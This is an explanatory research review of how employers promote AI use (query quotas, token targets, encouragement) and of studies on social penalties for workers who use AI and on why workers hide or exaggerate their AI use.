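An effect of 7% is surprisingly large for such a modest change. The salespeople sent about 30 fewer queries a month. If each one took five minutes, they saved two and a half hours, or about 1.5% of a working month. The researchers found that each additional repeated or off-task query was associated with 0.025% lower sales in the same month. At that rate, sending 28 fewer of them would correspond to 0.7% higher sales, a tenth of the estimated effect. The range of uncertainty is 1% to 14%, and the lower end seems more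 believable. The result is still good evidence that cutting the quota did not hurt sales.

### Why the study cannot compare a mandate with none

The findings on the lower target (the fall of 28.7 queries, its division into useful and useless ones, and the rise in sales) are causal if the branches would otherwise have followed similar trends. The fall from 31% to 18% is descriptive because it compares all queries sent under one target with all those sent under the other. Some of that improvement could have come from people learning to use the assistant over the year.

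The evidence on the introduction of the mandate is also descriptive. The order applied to every branch on the same day, so there was no comparison group. The assistant was only a month old, so more people would have tried it anyway. It is hard to believe that 31% of the staff would have done so in April without the order, but nobody can say how many would have tried it by the end of the year.

For the same reason, the study can't show whether the company was better off with a mandate than without one. Salespeople sold 7% more than they would have under a quota of 200, but this may only have recovered sales lost because of that quota. A target of 100 might be better than no target because it gets people started, or worse because almost a fifth of the queries were still repeated or off-task. Gong and colleagues do not claim to have found the best target, and they warn that one set too low may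 not get people past the effort of learning the tool.

### Tokens as a measure of work

Token counts are even easier to inflate than query counts, because an employee does not have to type anything more. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Most of the tokens came from background material, such as earlier messages and files, which the software resends to the model at every step. A typical call sent the model about 400 times as many tokens as it returned. An engineer can therefore use far more tokens by attaching extra files, letting a session run on or, as some did at Amazon, giving agents pointless tasks.

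JetBrains set no usage target, so its engineers' token counts show how well token use measures output before a target distorts it. Researchers followed 404 engineers for five weeks and counted their commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program's code. They compared each engineer's weeks only with that engineer's other weeks, so that differences between people's jobs and habits would not affect the result. In weeks when engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, a week at the 90th percentile of token use took between 39 and 240 times as many tokens as one at the 10th percentile.

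Tokens that don't lead to a commit may still be useful. In a separate survey at JetBrains, technical staff evaluated the coding agents they had used that week, and in 89% of the evaluations they had used them for something besides coding, such as research, planning or analysing data. But staff also often complained of wrong or low-quality output, and the token count includes both useful and useless work.

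If the link between tokens and commits were causal, making engineers double their token use would raise their commits by about 10%. A target would probably achieve less, because the engineers at JetBrains chose when to use agents, presumably where they expected some benefit. An engineer who is short of a quota at the end of the month has to use them on whatever work is left. Agarwal and colleagues advise companies not to judge engineers' output by their token use, even when nobody is gaming the measure.

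An employer could set a target for output instead. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of a company that told its engineers to double the number of code changes they completed. The number rose 2.09-fold, while spending on AI rose at least twentyfold. But engineers can inflate a count of code changes too, for example by splitting one change into two.

*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding completed tasks per unit of cost, with somebody independent checking that each task is complete. This gives people a reason to stop using AI once further use costs more than it adds. In the researchers' simulations, the scheme made AI-assisted work more efficient with little loss in completed tasks. They have not tested it on employees, and it depends on being able to check the work. Checking is easier for a software fix with a clear test than for legal advice or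 a market analysis, and in Holmström and Milgrom's model the whole problem arises because the employer cannot check part of the job.

### Encouragement and expectation

Employers can also promote AI without counting its use. The largest study of how well this works, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations, including accounting, journalism, law, teaching and software development, where chatbots can help with some of the work. About 43% said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, 21% said it allowed them to, and 6% said it did not.

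Where employers had taken no initiative on chatbots, 41% of workers had used one for work at least once and 7% used one daily. Where employers only encouraged their use, these figures were 76% and 18%. Where employers provided a company chatbot without encouragement, 57% of workers had ever used one, and where they only offered training, 69% had, but neither measure raised daily use by more than two percentage points. Use was highest where employers did all three, with 93% of workers having tried a chatbot and 28% using one daily.

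An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), drew on the same survey but put use at 47% without encouragement and 83% with it. Both groups in that version included workers who had training or a company chatbot. The later version separates these workers out, which lowers both figures.

Encouragement made less difference to the time workers said they saved. Among chatbot users whose employers had taken no initiative, 15% reported saving more than an hour on days when they used a chatbot. The share was 18% with encouragement and 19% with all three measures. The earlier version put the average saving at 2.8% of working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. These are workers' own estimates, and people may exaggerate what AI does for them.

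Even a small rise in the average benefit is more encouraging than it looks, because people who start using a chatbot only when their employer recommends it probably have less to gain than those who started on their own, and should pull the average down. Humlum and Vestergaard make this point with a model of who adopts the tools, but they do not try to separate the benefit of encouragement from the change in who uses chatbots. Training on its own was associated with smaller reported savings. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some courses may be meant more to prevent misuse than to make people faster.

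Using chatbots has had little or no effect on workers' pay, on average. Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with non-users in official pay records up to December 2024, and ruled out an average effect of more than 2% on earnings or hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, RFBerlin's summary of the research, reports that 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks. It is therefore reasonable for employees to ask what they will gain from using AI, whether their employer encourages or requires it.

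Part of the link between encouragement and use may run the other way, from use to encouragement, as with Gallup's figures on supportive managers. Humlum and Vestergaard call their comparisons descriptive. The pattern held after they accounted for the firm's age, size and productivity and for workers' detailed tasks. It also held when they used colleagues' answers to determine the employer's policy, so it is not only a result of keen users remembering more encouragement.

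The Danish and Chinese usage rates can't be compared directly, and neither study compares compulsion with encouragement inside the same company. The 76% of Danish workers who used chatbots with encouragement alone could have used any chatbot in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. At MedTech Corp in China, 59% of staff had used the company's assistant after three months under a fine, but that study covers only this one internal tool over four months.

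A classroom study comes closer to showing what happens when AI use becomes expected rather than optional. In *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing*, Shakil, Denny and colleagues (2027) surveyed three successive years of students in a first-year computing course, who each wrote two short essays. AI use was optional in 2024 and 2025. For the first essay, 59% of students used it in 2024 and 64% in 2025. For the second, 69% and 68% did, so another year of familiarity with AI made no significant difference. In 2026 the teachers expected students to use AI, and 93% did so for both essays.

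The students were different each year, and the teachers redesigned the assignment when they changed the policy. Students in 2026 had to write a complete draft themselves, ask an AI tool to refine it, reject any suggestion that changed their argument, and reflect on the result, though those who did not want to use AI could still submit an essay. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise came from the expectation and how much from the clear instructions.

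The instructions also seem to have influenced what students used AI for, which a quota of queries or tokens cannot do. Among students who used AI for the first essay, the share who used it for grammar and style rose from 61% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, while the share who used it for brainstorming fell from 47% to 15%. On the second essay in 2026, AI users averaged 14.8 points out of 16 and the few non-users averaged 14.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

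## Are people judged more harshly when they use AI?

Managers, colleagues and clients may think less of employees who use AI, including those who do so to satisfy their employer. Most experiments published since 2025 have found that people rate a worker lower for using AI, even when the work is identical. The drop is usually small to medium, and in some experiments it disappeared when the evaluator also used AI or when the task clearly suited AI.

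### Ratings of the worker

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, describes the first, in which 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and co-workers to see them as lazier, less competent, less diligent and easier to replace. They also said they would be less likely to tell anyone about the tool.

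The second experiment tested whether they were right to worry. In it, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source such as a colleague, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than both of the other groups, so they weren't simply looking down on anyone who needed help. But the participants saw none of the employees' work, and they may have assumed that the AI users had done poor work.

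Phyliss Jia Gai of Peking University and her colleagues removed that possibility by showing the same snippet of code to 1,026 engineers at a large technology company, half of them women. The researchers randomly varied whether the supposed author was a man or a woman and whether that person was said to have used AI. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, report that reviewers rated the author's competence 9% lower when they believed AI had helped. Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, gives average ratings of 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it on an 11-point scale, an effect size (d) of 0.31.

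The reviewers' average ratings of the code with and without AI differed by only 0.12 points, which could easily be chance. They rated the engineer 9% worse, a figure that LeadDev, a publication for software managers, mistakenly applied to the code. So workers can lose standing for using AI even when reviewers think their work is just as good.

### Trust after disclosure

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, and in all of them participants trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. Trust here means willingness to rely on someone, which a manager may lack even for an employee she thinks is capable. In these experiments, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted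 a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

According to Glessmer's (2025) notes on the research, students in the grading experiment had less trust in a teacher who had used AI than in one who had given the grading to a teaching assistant or one who said nothing about it.

Schilke and Reimann also tested whether people could disclose AI use without being trusted less. Trust fell even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a company rule requiring everyone to disclose would not by itself protect those who comply. Trust fell most when someone else exposed the AI use, for example with detection software.

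These comparisons depend on what people assume when nobody mentions AI. Participants in the control groups presumably pictured a person working unaided. If readers come to suspect AI use in every report, employees who say nothing will lose some of the benefit of that assumption, and the measured penalty for disclosing AI use will shrink even if people are no more tolerant of it.

### When the judgement costs money

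Survey participants lose nothing by giving a stranger a low rating, and they may be more careful when they have something at stake. In their third experiment, Reif and colleagues had 801 people do a visual task and report how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI themselves tended to choose the candidate who never used it, while managers who used it often were more likely to choose the daily user.

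Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would give up their own money to punish someone for using AI. They first paid British workers to count emojis, such as frogs scattered among pieces of broccoli, in five increasingly difficult grids. Workers earned 20p for each correct count, and nearly all of them could press a button to see an answer from Google's AI model Gemini. The researchers used only grids that Gemini had counted correctly.

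The researchers then gave 40p each to 491 other people, a representative sample of the UK population. These people could keep the money or spend some of it to destroy a worker's £1 bonus, with each 1p spent destroying 5p. They gained nothing by spending it, and they knew every worker they judged had counted all five grids correctly.

On average, punishers destroyed about 10% of the bonus of a worker who had no access to AI, so some people were willing to reduce a worker's earnings even when AI use was impossible. The average share destroyed rose with each grid the worker had used AI for, from 14% for one grid to 36% for all five. The median was lower, at 20%, which means that a minority who destroyed most or all of the bonus pulled the average up. Destroying 36% of a bonus cost the punisher about 7p.

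Some workers reported their own AI use instead of having it recorded. Participants destroyed 11.5% of the bonus when a worker claimed not to have used AI, compared with 9.7% when a record showed that the worker had not used it. Participants seem to have doubted the claim, although the difference is small.

Each participant made 13 of these decisions in a row, and little besides AI use changed between them, which may have suggested to participants that AI use ought to matter. The results were similar, though, when the researchers analysed only each person's first block of decisions. The task is a greater problem. Nobody needs to know how many frogs are in a grid, so the bonus rewards only the worker's effort, and a worker who presses the button five times has contributed almost nothing. In contrast, a client who pays for a market analysis wants the analysis itself. The experiment is good evidence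 that some people disapprove of AI use strongly enough to pay to act on their disapproval, but the 36% figure is weak evidence of how harshly they would treat a colleague.

### Why people mark AI users down

The explanation with the most direct support is that AI use looks like a lack of effort. In Reif and colleagues' fourth experiment, 1,006 people evaluated candidates for either a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. Some candidates regularly used AI and others used traditional tools such as Microsoft Office. Participants who did not use AI were more likely to think the AI users were lazy, and therefore rated them a worse fit for the job, especially for the manual task. But for the digital task, participants rated AI users as slightly more suitable than the others, which suggests that a tool's usefulness for the job can outweigh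 the impression of laziness.

Readers give the same explanation in their own words. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) counted 103 comments about a lack of human effort, and these became harsher as the disclosed share of AI writing rose. One reader, told that AI had written 70% of a text, complained that the author had put in "barely any effort to proofread". *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, points to the effort heuristic, the habit of taking time and effort as signs of quality, which leads people to think less of quick work even if it is good.

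Saved effort can't be the whole explanation, because a colleague's help saves effort too. Participants may assume that AI saves much more effort, or that AI users waste the time they gain. Reif told Dolan that she would like to study what people assume about that time.

AI use may also suggest a lack of skill. In their poster *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, Reif, Larrick and Soll argue that AI reduces the effort and ability needed to get a result, so observers can't judge the worker's effort or ability from it. Gai and her colleagues, quoted in HR Reporter's *'Competence penalty'*, similarly argue that using technology for a task signals a "lack of competence to perform the task independently". Their experiment supports this, since reviewers lowered their rating of the engineer but not of the code.

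It is hard to tell from ratings alone whether people judge AI users for a lack of skill or a lack of effort. In the emoji experiment, people who saw heavier AI use rated the worker as both lazier and less competent, and the two correlations were equally strong (0.49 and −0.49). The punishment is a better clue, because the punishers would never work with the person whose bonus they destroyed. They had a reason to spend money if they believed the person had not earned the bonus, but not if they only doubted the person's skill.

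Schilke and Reimann favour a third explanation, that AI use seems illegitimate. They define legitimacy as the perception that someone's actions are proper or appropriate in the setting. A human resources manager who shortlists applicants with ChatGPT may do it quickly and well, but her team may feel that someone in her job isn't supposed to choose people this way.

Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divide legitimacy into typicality (whether the practice is normal), commitment (whether the person is dedicated to the job) and authenticity (whether the work reflects the person's own judgement). They asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and reading a letter in which the managing director dismissed a co-worker. Half of them saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and they trusted him less. Their average trust rating was 2.38, compared with 2.81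 for the other half. The effect size (d) was 0.46, but the sample was small, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly twice that. A supplementary experiment showed the same pattern.

According to Schilke and Reimann, people first notice that AI use is unusual, and only then question the person's commitment and authenticity. The researchers acknowledge that their data fit this order but do not establish it, because they measured all three perceptions without manipulating any of them. Their explanation also overlaps with the others, since their idea of commitment includes effort, and some of the people they interviewed about the human resources manager said she was taking the easy route. Of the 130 people they asked, 54 had no objection, and the researchers did not ask them anything further about legitimacy.

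The legitimacy explanation is most useful where effort and skill explain little. Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted a human who disclosed AI use even less than an AI agent that did the same task alone. Distrust of machines can't explain this, because people would then have trusted the AI agent least. The researchers attribute the result to the ambiguous role of a human who works with AI, which makes it unclear who is responsible for the work. If they are right, the penalty should weaken as AI use becomes ordinary. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), a code-review experiment, detected no penalty among professionals, nearly all of whom used AI to generate code.

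A fourth possibility is that AI use suggests a lack of care for the recipient. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), who found that people were criticised much less for using AI for practical jobs, such as writing code or organising schedules, than for social tasks. Everett explains that people who use AI for tasks "that bind us together" seem to care less about the task and what it represents. The explanation based on skill hardly applies to a condolence message, which takes little skill and which the recipient doesn't need to be well written. But Gai's reviewers also marked down the author of a piece of code, which has no recipient whose feelings could be hurt.

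How much each explanation matters therefore seems to depend on the kind of work. Doubts about skill probably do the most harm to a programmer, while doubts about care probably do the most harm to a manager who sends a thank-you note. Patients may look for both skill and care in a family doctor. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people assessed advertisements for fictitious doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than those who said they never used it, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. This comparison did not include doctors who didn't mention AI, so some of the difference could come from people favoring doctors who promise never to use it.

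### Who bears more of the penalty

In Gai's experiment, AI use lowered women's ratings more than men's. The rated competence of a female engineer fell by 0.83 points, or 13% (d = 0.42), and that of a male engineer by 0.41 points, or 6% (d = 0.21). Women also started from a lower rating. Calculated from the averages that Çıtak reports, the rating of a woman said to have written the code without AI was about 6.6, the same as that of a man said to have used it.

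The harshest judges were men who had not adopted the company's AI tool. They rated a woman 1.79 points (26%) lower if she used AI, a large effect (d = 0.89). Gai told HR Reporter that the penalty came mostly from senior men. Reviewers who had adopted the tool imposed no significant penalty.

The gap between the penalties for women and men is less certain than these figures suggest. A rough calculation from the reported effect sizes shows that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eleven. Gai said in the interview that men's ratings stay the same when they use AI, but the reported drop of 0.41 points for men is probably real. Both men and women appear to have lost standing, and women probably lost more.

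Other experiments have not found such a gap. Reif and colleagues varied the employees' age, gender and occupation across 384 descriptions, and the penalty was similar throughout. In the study of doctors' advertisements, the penalty was largely independent of the doctor's demographics. The results may differ because Gai's reviewers were engineers in a workplace where women are a minority and colleagues already question their competence, whereas the other participants were members of the public judging people in a range of jobs.

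The evidence about older workers is weaker. Acar and colleagues write that the penalty was "more severe for women and older workers", but the experiment, as Çıtak describes it, varied only the author's gender and AI use. The evidence on age comes from two other parts of the research. Among the company's 28,698 engineers, 41% had tried the AI tool after a year, compared with 31% of the women and, according to Harvard Business Review's *Research* (2025), 39% of those aged 40 and over. In a survey of 919 engineers, those aged 32 or more were also slightly more likely to expect their manager to think less of them for using AI. Their average answer was 1.96 on a seven-point scale, against 1.77 for younger engineers, so few in either group expected much of a penalty. Older engineers may fear the penalty more, but neither finding shows that they are judged more harshly.

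Workers can also lose standing when people wrongly suspect them of using AI. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) showed Americans profiles of fictitious freelance writers, each with a sample press release. Humans had written all the releases, but the researchers made half sound more like AI by adding wordy descriptions and rare synonyms. For example, "Meet friendly villagers" became "Encounter affable villagers". Participants then rated how strongly they suspected AI use, how good the writing was and how likely they were to hire the writer.

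The researchers compared different groups of writers in three experiments with 334, 334 and 272 participants. Participants suspected men of using AI 42.2% of the time and women 35.3% of the time, perhaps because they associate men with technology. They suspected writers with East Asian names and photographs 42.0% of the time and white Americans 35.1% of the time, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for writing style. They suspected black and white writers at similar rates.

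Participants were much less likely to say they would hire a writer when they suspected that AI had written the text. Those who were sure a human had written it put their likelihood of hiring the writer at about 75 out of 100, compared with about 40 among those who were sure it was AI. The drop was similar for every group. If one group were suspected seven percentage points more often than another, its average hiring score would therefore be at most two or three points lower, so the difference in suspicion between groups does much less harm than the suspicion itself.

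However, the drop from 75 to 40 probably overstates the effect of suspicion. The researchers randomized the writing style but not whether readers suspected AI, and a reader who dislikes a text may blame AI for it. Some writers who seemed to lose work because readers suspected AI may have lost it because readers thought the writing was poor.

*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* cites studies in which people who thought AI had been used judged novices more harshly than established professionals. Experience may offer some protection because established professionals can point to earlier work, which a beginner may not have.

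*AI generated identical résumés for a man and a woman* (Pringle, 2026), a Fortune article from May 2026, describes a further test. Zehra Chatoo, founder of the think tank Code For Good Now, showed 1,000 British adults the same AI-generated résumé under the name of either Emily or James Clarke. Everyone knew that AI had helped to write it. Reviewers were 22% more likely to question Emily's trustworthiness than James's, and twice as likely to doubt her competence. One wrote that she "can't even write a CV herself", while another thought that James "just needed a bit of help".

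This is weaker evidence than Gai's experiment. The article does not explain how Chatoo recruited people or divided them between the two résumés, or how precise the differences are. It also does not mention a version of the résumé written without AI. If reviewers would have trusted Emily less than James even without AI, the test measured ordinary bias against women rather than an extra penalty for using AI.

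### Is the judgement reasonable?

One could object that if AI helps weak workers more than strong ones, good work done with AI is weaker evidence of skill, so it is reasonable for these evaluators to be less impressed by it.

Suppose half of a company's engineers are strong and half are weak. Without AI, 80% of the strong engineers and 20% of the weak ones can write a certain function correctly, so a correct function is 80% likely to come from a strong engineer. With AI, 90% of the strong engineers and 70% of the weak ones succeed, so a correct function is only 56% likely to come from a strong engineer (90 out of 160). A reviewer who knows this should think as highly of the code as before but less highly of its author, as Gai's reviewers did.

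*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) finds that an AI writing tool on a freelance platform can make cover letters less informative, because less skilled writers can now produce well-tailored ones. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), a theoretical paper, presents a model in which AI use is itself a sign of low ability, because less able people save more effort by using AI and so are the ones who buy it, while the more able often do the work by hand.

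But the conclusion changes if strong workers are more likely to use AI. Suppose that 60% of the strong engineers in the example use it and only 30% of the weak ones. Out of 100 strong and 100 weak engineers, 54 strong and 21 weak ones would then write a correct function with AI, and 32 strong and 14 weak ones would write it without. Strong engineers would have written 72% of the correct functions made with AI and 70% of those made without it, so the reviewer should ignore the AI use. Whether the penalty is reasonable therefore depends on who uses AI in a particular workplace, which few evaluators are likely to know.

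The hiring experiment suggests that many of them guess. Managers who used AI and managers who didn't were choosing for the same task, and both earned more if they chose well, but they tended to prefer opposite candidates, so they can't both have been right. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), another hiring experiment, similarly found that recruiters who often used AI rewarded candidates with AI skills much more than other recruiters did. Its results also suggest that presentation matters, since listing "AI skills" on a résumé improved candidates' prospects, whereas getting help from AI with a task lowers people's opinion of a worker.

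The objection doesn't fit other findings well. It would justify marking women down more than men for using AI only if AI use revealed more about a woman's skill, and there is no obvious reason why it would. It also doesn't explain why people gave up their own money to destroy the bonuses of strangers whose skill didn't matter to them.

Help with writing doesn't always hide what an employer needs to know. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a field experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which jobseekers who received help from a non-generative writing tool got more jobs and higher wages, with no sign that their employers were less satisfied. Clumsy writing may have kept employers from recognizing good workers. A worker's own effort can also count when AI drafts the cover letter. *Signaling in the Age of AI* finds that freelancers who spent longer than usual editing the AI's draft were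 more likely to receive an offer. Employers can also test how well candidates work without AI by setting a task on which it isn't allowed.

An employer that requires AI may also have little reason to care about unaided skill, except for catching the AI's mistakes. Most of its work will be done with AI, so how well a person works with the tools matters more. A reviewer may still reasonably wonder whether the person who submitted a piece of code could repair it. Two people can submit identical code and differ in that ability, so the identical ratings for the code in Gai's experiment do not show whether the lower ratings for its author were unfair.

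By holding the work constant, researchers can attribute a difference in ratings to the belief that AI was involved rather than to worse work. This method doesn't show whether using AI harms a worker's reputation overall, because people use AI to change the work. Delivering better code, or delivering it two days earlier, might raise an engineer's rating by more than the 0.62 points that Gai's reviewers deducted, while AI-written code that keeps failing would lower it further.

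Nearly all of these evaluators were also judging strangers. Reif told Dolan she could not say how opinions would change about an employee long known for hard work who starts using AI, and that the penalty might be weaker among people who already work together.

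## Why do workers hide or exaggerate their AI use?

Workers have a reason to hide their AI use if they expect to lose standing for it, and a reason to exaggerate it if their employers evaluate them on it. Many people face both pressures at once. An analyst at a company that requires AI use might tell her manager that AI now helps with everything she does, then hide its use from a client by removing words typical of chatbots from a report.

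Surveys find that many workers hide their AI use. OODA Loop's *Why Employees Aren't Transparent About Their AI Usage* cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne of more than 48,000 people, in which 57% of employees admitted hiding their AI use. The payroll company Gusto found that 45% of US employees had used AI at work without telling their supervisors, according to EMARKETER's *Workers wary of AI but rely on it daily*. In Atlassian's study, however, most workers said they were open about it. Both results can be true, because someone who is usually open about AI but once failed to mention it would belong in both Gusto's 45% and Atlassian's majority. Staying silent often breaks no rule, since most workplaces do not require disclosure, according to Euronews' *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* (2026). The same article reports that 39% of workers had submitted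 AI-assisted work without saying so and 30% had accepted praise for work that AI largely produced.

### An experiment with visible AI use

People may avoid AI because they fear being judged or because they distrust its answers, and these reasons are hard to separate in a survey. David Almog of Northwestern University separated them in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, a field experiment on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. In July 2025 he hired 450 American freelancers at $10 each to sort images into categories for about half an hour. For each image, they gave their own answer, saw an AI system's recommendation, and could then switch to it. Almog offered 30% of them a second session at double the pay, choosing them with the help of ratings from a human resources specialist.

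For one group, the specialist saw only how many final answers were correct. For another, the specialist also saw how often each worker had changed an answer to match the AI's. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that Almog had asked for ratings based only on how accurate each worker would probably be in another session of the same task with the same AI. So a worker who followed good advice had little obvious reason to worry.

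Workers whose AI use was visible switched to the AI's answer 26.2% of the time, compared with 30.5% of those whose use was private, a relative drop of 14%. They were also less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. Both differences were statistically significant. Workers with visible use spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at choosing which recommendations to follow. Per hundred images, they accepted the AI's answer about four fewer times and got almost three more images wrong, so most of the extra advice they rejected must have been right.

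To reassure a third group, Almog told them that the specialist knew about their strong record on Upwork, but they still cut their AI use. He also let workers choose whether the public feedback on their profile would emphasise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. The share who chose confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also show whether they had used AI more or less than average. They seem to have worried more about appearing unable to trust their own judgement than about looking lazy.

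Their fear had some basis, since the workers Almog rehired to score each other's profiles marked down AI use even though their pay depended only on accuracy. They took off slightly more for three extra uses of the AI's advice than for one wrong answer. These ratings came from the rehired workers, though, not the specialist.

Even so, the workers were probably wrong to rely less on AI. Based on how the rehired workers weighed AI reliance and accuracy, relying on AI 4.3 percentage points less would raise a worker's score by about 1.5 points, but the resulting loss of accuracy would lower it by about 2.7. If the specialist judged similarly, the workers' attempt to protect their image lowered both their accuracy and their rating.

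The experiment used an AI system that recommends labels, not a chatbot that writes text. Its workers could hide their AI use only by using it less, whereas an office worker can often keep using a chatbot and say nothing. But workers cared about more than money. In a companion experiment, Almog found that people used AI less when an observer could see it, even if the observer's opinion had no effect on their pay and using less AI lowered their chances of a bonus.

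### Efficiency or deception?

Workers treat some kinds of hidden AI use differently from others. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work, with 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists. An AI interviewer built by Anthropic conducted the interviews, which lasted 10 to 15 minutes each. The researchers used another language model to identify what AI might hide from an audience: whether the words were the worker's own, whether the worker could stand behind the content, how uncertain they had been, whether they had paid attention, and how much effort had gone into the work.

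Workers often tried to preserve their voice and their ability to answer for the content. The researchers counted 344 cases in which workers kept AI from obscuring one of these and 464 in which they let it. Some rewrote AI-drafted emails to sound like themselves. One scientist checked every reference in an application because AI often invented quotations and the reviewers would know the subject. Workers protected their uncertainty, attention and effort much less often, letting AI obscure them in 822 cases and avoiding this in only 50. One software developer "had AI do all the work" but appeared to colleagues to be leading the project.

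Interviewees generally described AI meeting notes and summaries as efficient rather than evasive, but teachers felt differently about grading. Grading student writing made up 43% of the cases in which people refused to use AI to fake attention. These teachers did not want to appear to have read work they hadn't.

Many workers see little wrong with concealing how much effort AI saved them, but in the experiments of Reif and colleagues, the main complaint about AI users was that they looked lazy. Hiding uncertainty can also hurt the worker. A senior colleague may offer help after reading a junior employee's hesitant email, but won't after reading a confident one written by a chatbot.

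The researchers counted anyone who created or merely allowed the concealment, so the 822 cases can include people who sent a polished email without thinking about it as well as people who set out to mislead. The model's labels agreed fairly well with those of two human coders overall, but poorly on whether workers could stand behind the content. The difference between the two groups of cases is large enough that some mislabelling would not erase it, and it also appeared in the human coders' own labels for 50 interviews.

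Van Nuenen and colleagues conclude that if a rule required everyone to disclose all AI use, workers would write dutiful statements but the concealment would continue. They recommend that employers specify which parts of the work a person must do and who is entitled to check. For instance, a law firm could tell its associates that they may draft with AI but must read every case they cite.

### Skills that workers keep to themselves

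Some workers hide their use of AI because they take pride in removing the signs of it. Xia and colleagues interviewed such workers, who were not hiding from a ban, because the study excluded people whose employers banned generative AI. Earlier researchers had mostly attributed this behavior to shame or a wish for status. The interviewees also learned from tips that colleagues shared, but a worker who has removed the evidence of AI would find it awkward to explain her method to others.

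Some workers are open about using AI but keep their best methods secret. Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers of the University of Southern California interviewed a doctor who had written a template of instructions for DoximityGPT, a medical AI tool his organisation had approved. He said the template gave "astoundingly good results". He had not shared it with his colleagues, although they had told him they were struggling with the same tool and he believed the template would help them.

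Research on silence at work has mostly studied people who withhold bad news or ethical concerns. In Harvard Business Review's *Why Employees Aren’t Transparent About Their AI Usage* (2026), Anicich and Brouwers argue that AI adds another kind of silence, "the suppression of solutions", because a worker can easily hide a method that cuts a three-hour task to 20 minutes. According to USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?*, the two researchers found that mistrust of the organisation discourages workers from being open about their AI use.

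A worker who reveals that AI lets her finish a three-hour task in 20 minutes gives her employer two hours and 40 minutes to fill with other tasks, or a reason to employ fewer people. Trattner (2026) argues in *The question behind AI panic* that workers may hide what they gain from AI because working faster makes them look replaceable. In a survey by the software company Ivanti, reported by Braun (2025) in Fortune, 36% of workers who kept their AI use secret liked having an advantage over their peers and 30% feared losing their jobs. Gusto found that 24% of employees thought their company profited from their use of AI while they saw no financial benefit.

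An experiment supports the idea that mistrust makes people share less. *Labor as Capital* reports that workers who were told how employers may use data about their work were 6.38% less willing than other workers to share work-related information from their private messages or personal AI prompt history with their employer. Harvard's D3, a research institute, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Half of the 971 participants watched a video explaining that companies can train AI systems on records of people's work, and those who were more aware of this gave up meaningful payments to protect their data. The 6% drop is small and concerns what people said they would do, but the participants' willingness to give up money suggests that they meant it. An employer who asks staff to document their best prompts may well meet the same reluctance.

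### When nobody asks

Many freelancers don't tell their clients about their AI use, even though they have no employer to mistrust. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* drew on interviews with 41 freelancers and surveys of 100 other freelancers and 145 clients. It identifies five approaches to disclosure, the most common of which was to tell a client only when asked.

Many freelancers didn't disclose their AI use because they thought there was nothing to reveal. Nearly two-thirds (63.5%) believed that clients could recognise AI use most of the time just by looking at the work, and one took a client's failure to mention it as "a silent 'yes'". Clients were much less confident, rating their own ability to detect AI at 3.11 out of 5, and the platforms gave them no tools for detecting it. Hostile clients were not the main reason, since 81% of clients encouraged AI use in some form and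 only 14% discouraged it entirely.

Freelancers also inferred from the terms of a job that they could use AI. One took a request for 500 spreadsheet tasks by the following Wednesday as clear permission. Others compared AI to Microsoft Office, which nobody expects a freelancer to declare. But clients and freelancers often disagreed about which uses were minor. Freelancers considered drafting emails minor, while clients considered an email to a customer a major task. Clients always considered generating ideas a major task, but many freelancers did not if they used AI only for early brainstorming.

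A written policy does not necessarily lead workers to disclose their AI use. Clients more often demanded disclosure when their policy discouraged or prohibited AI, but freelancers were more forthcoming when the policy encouraged it.

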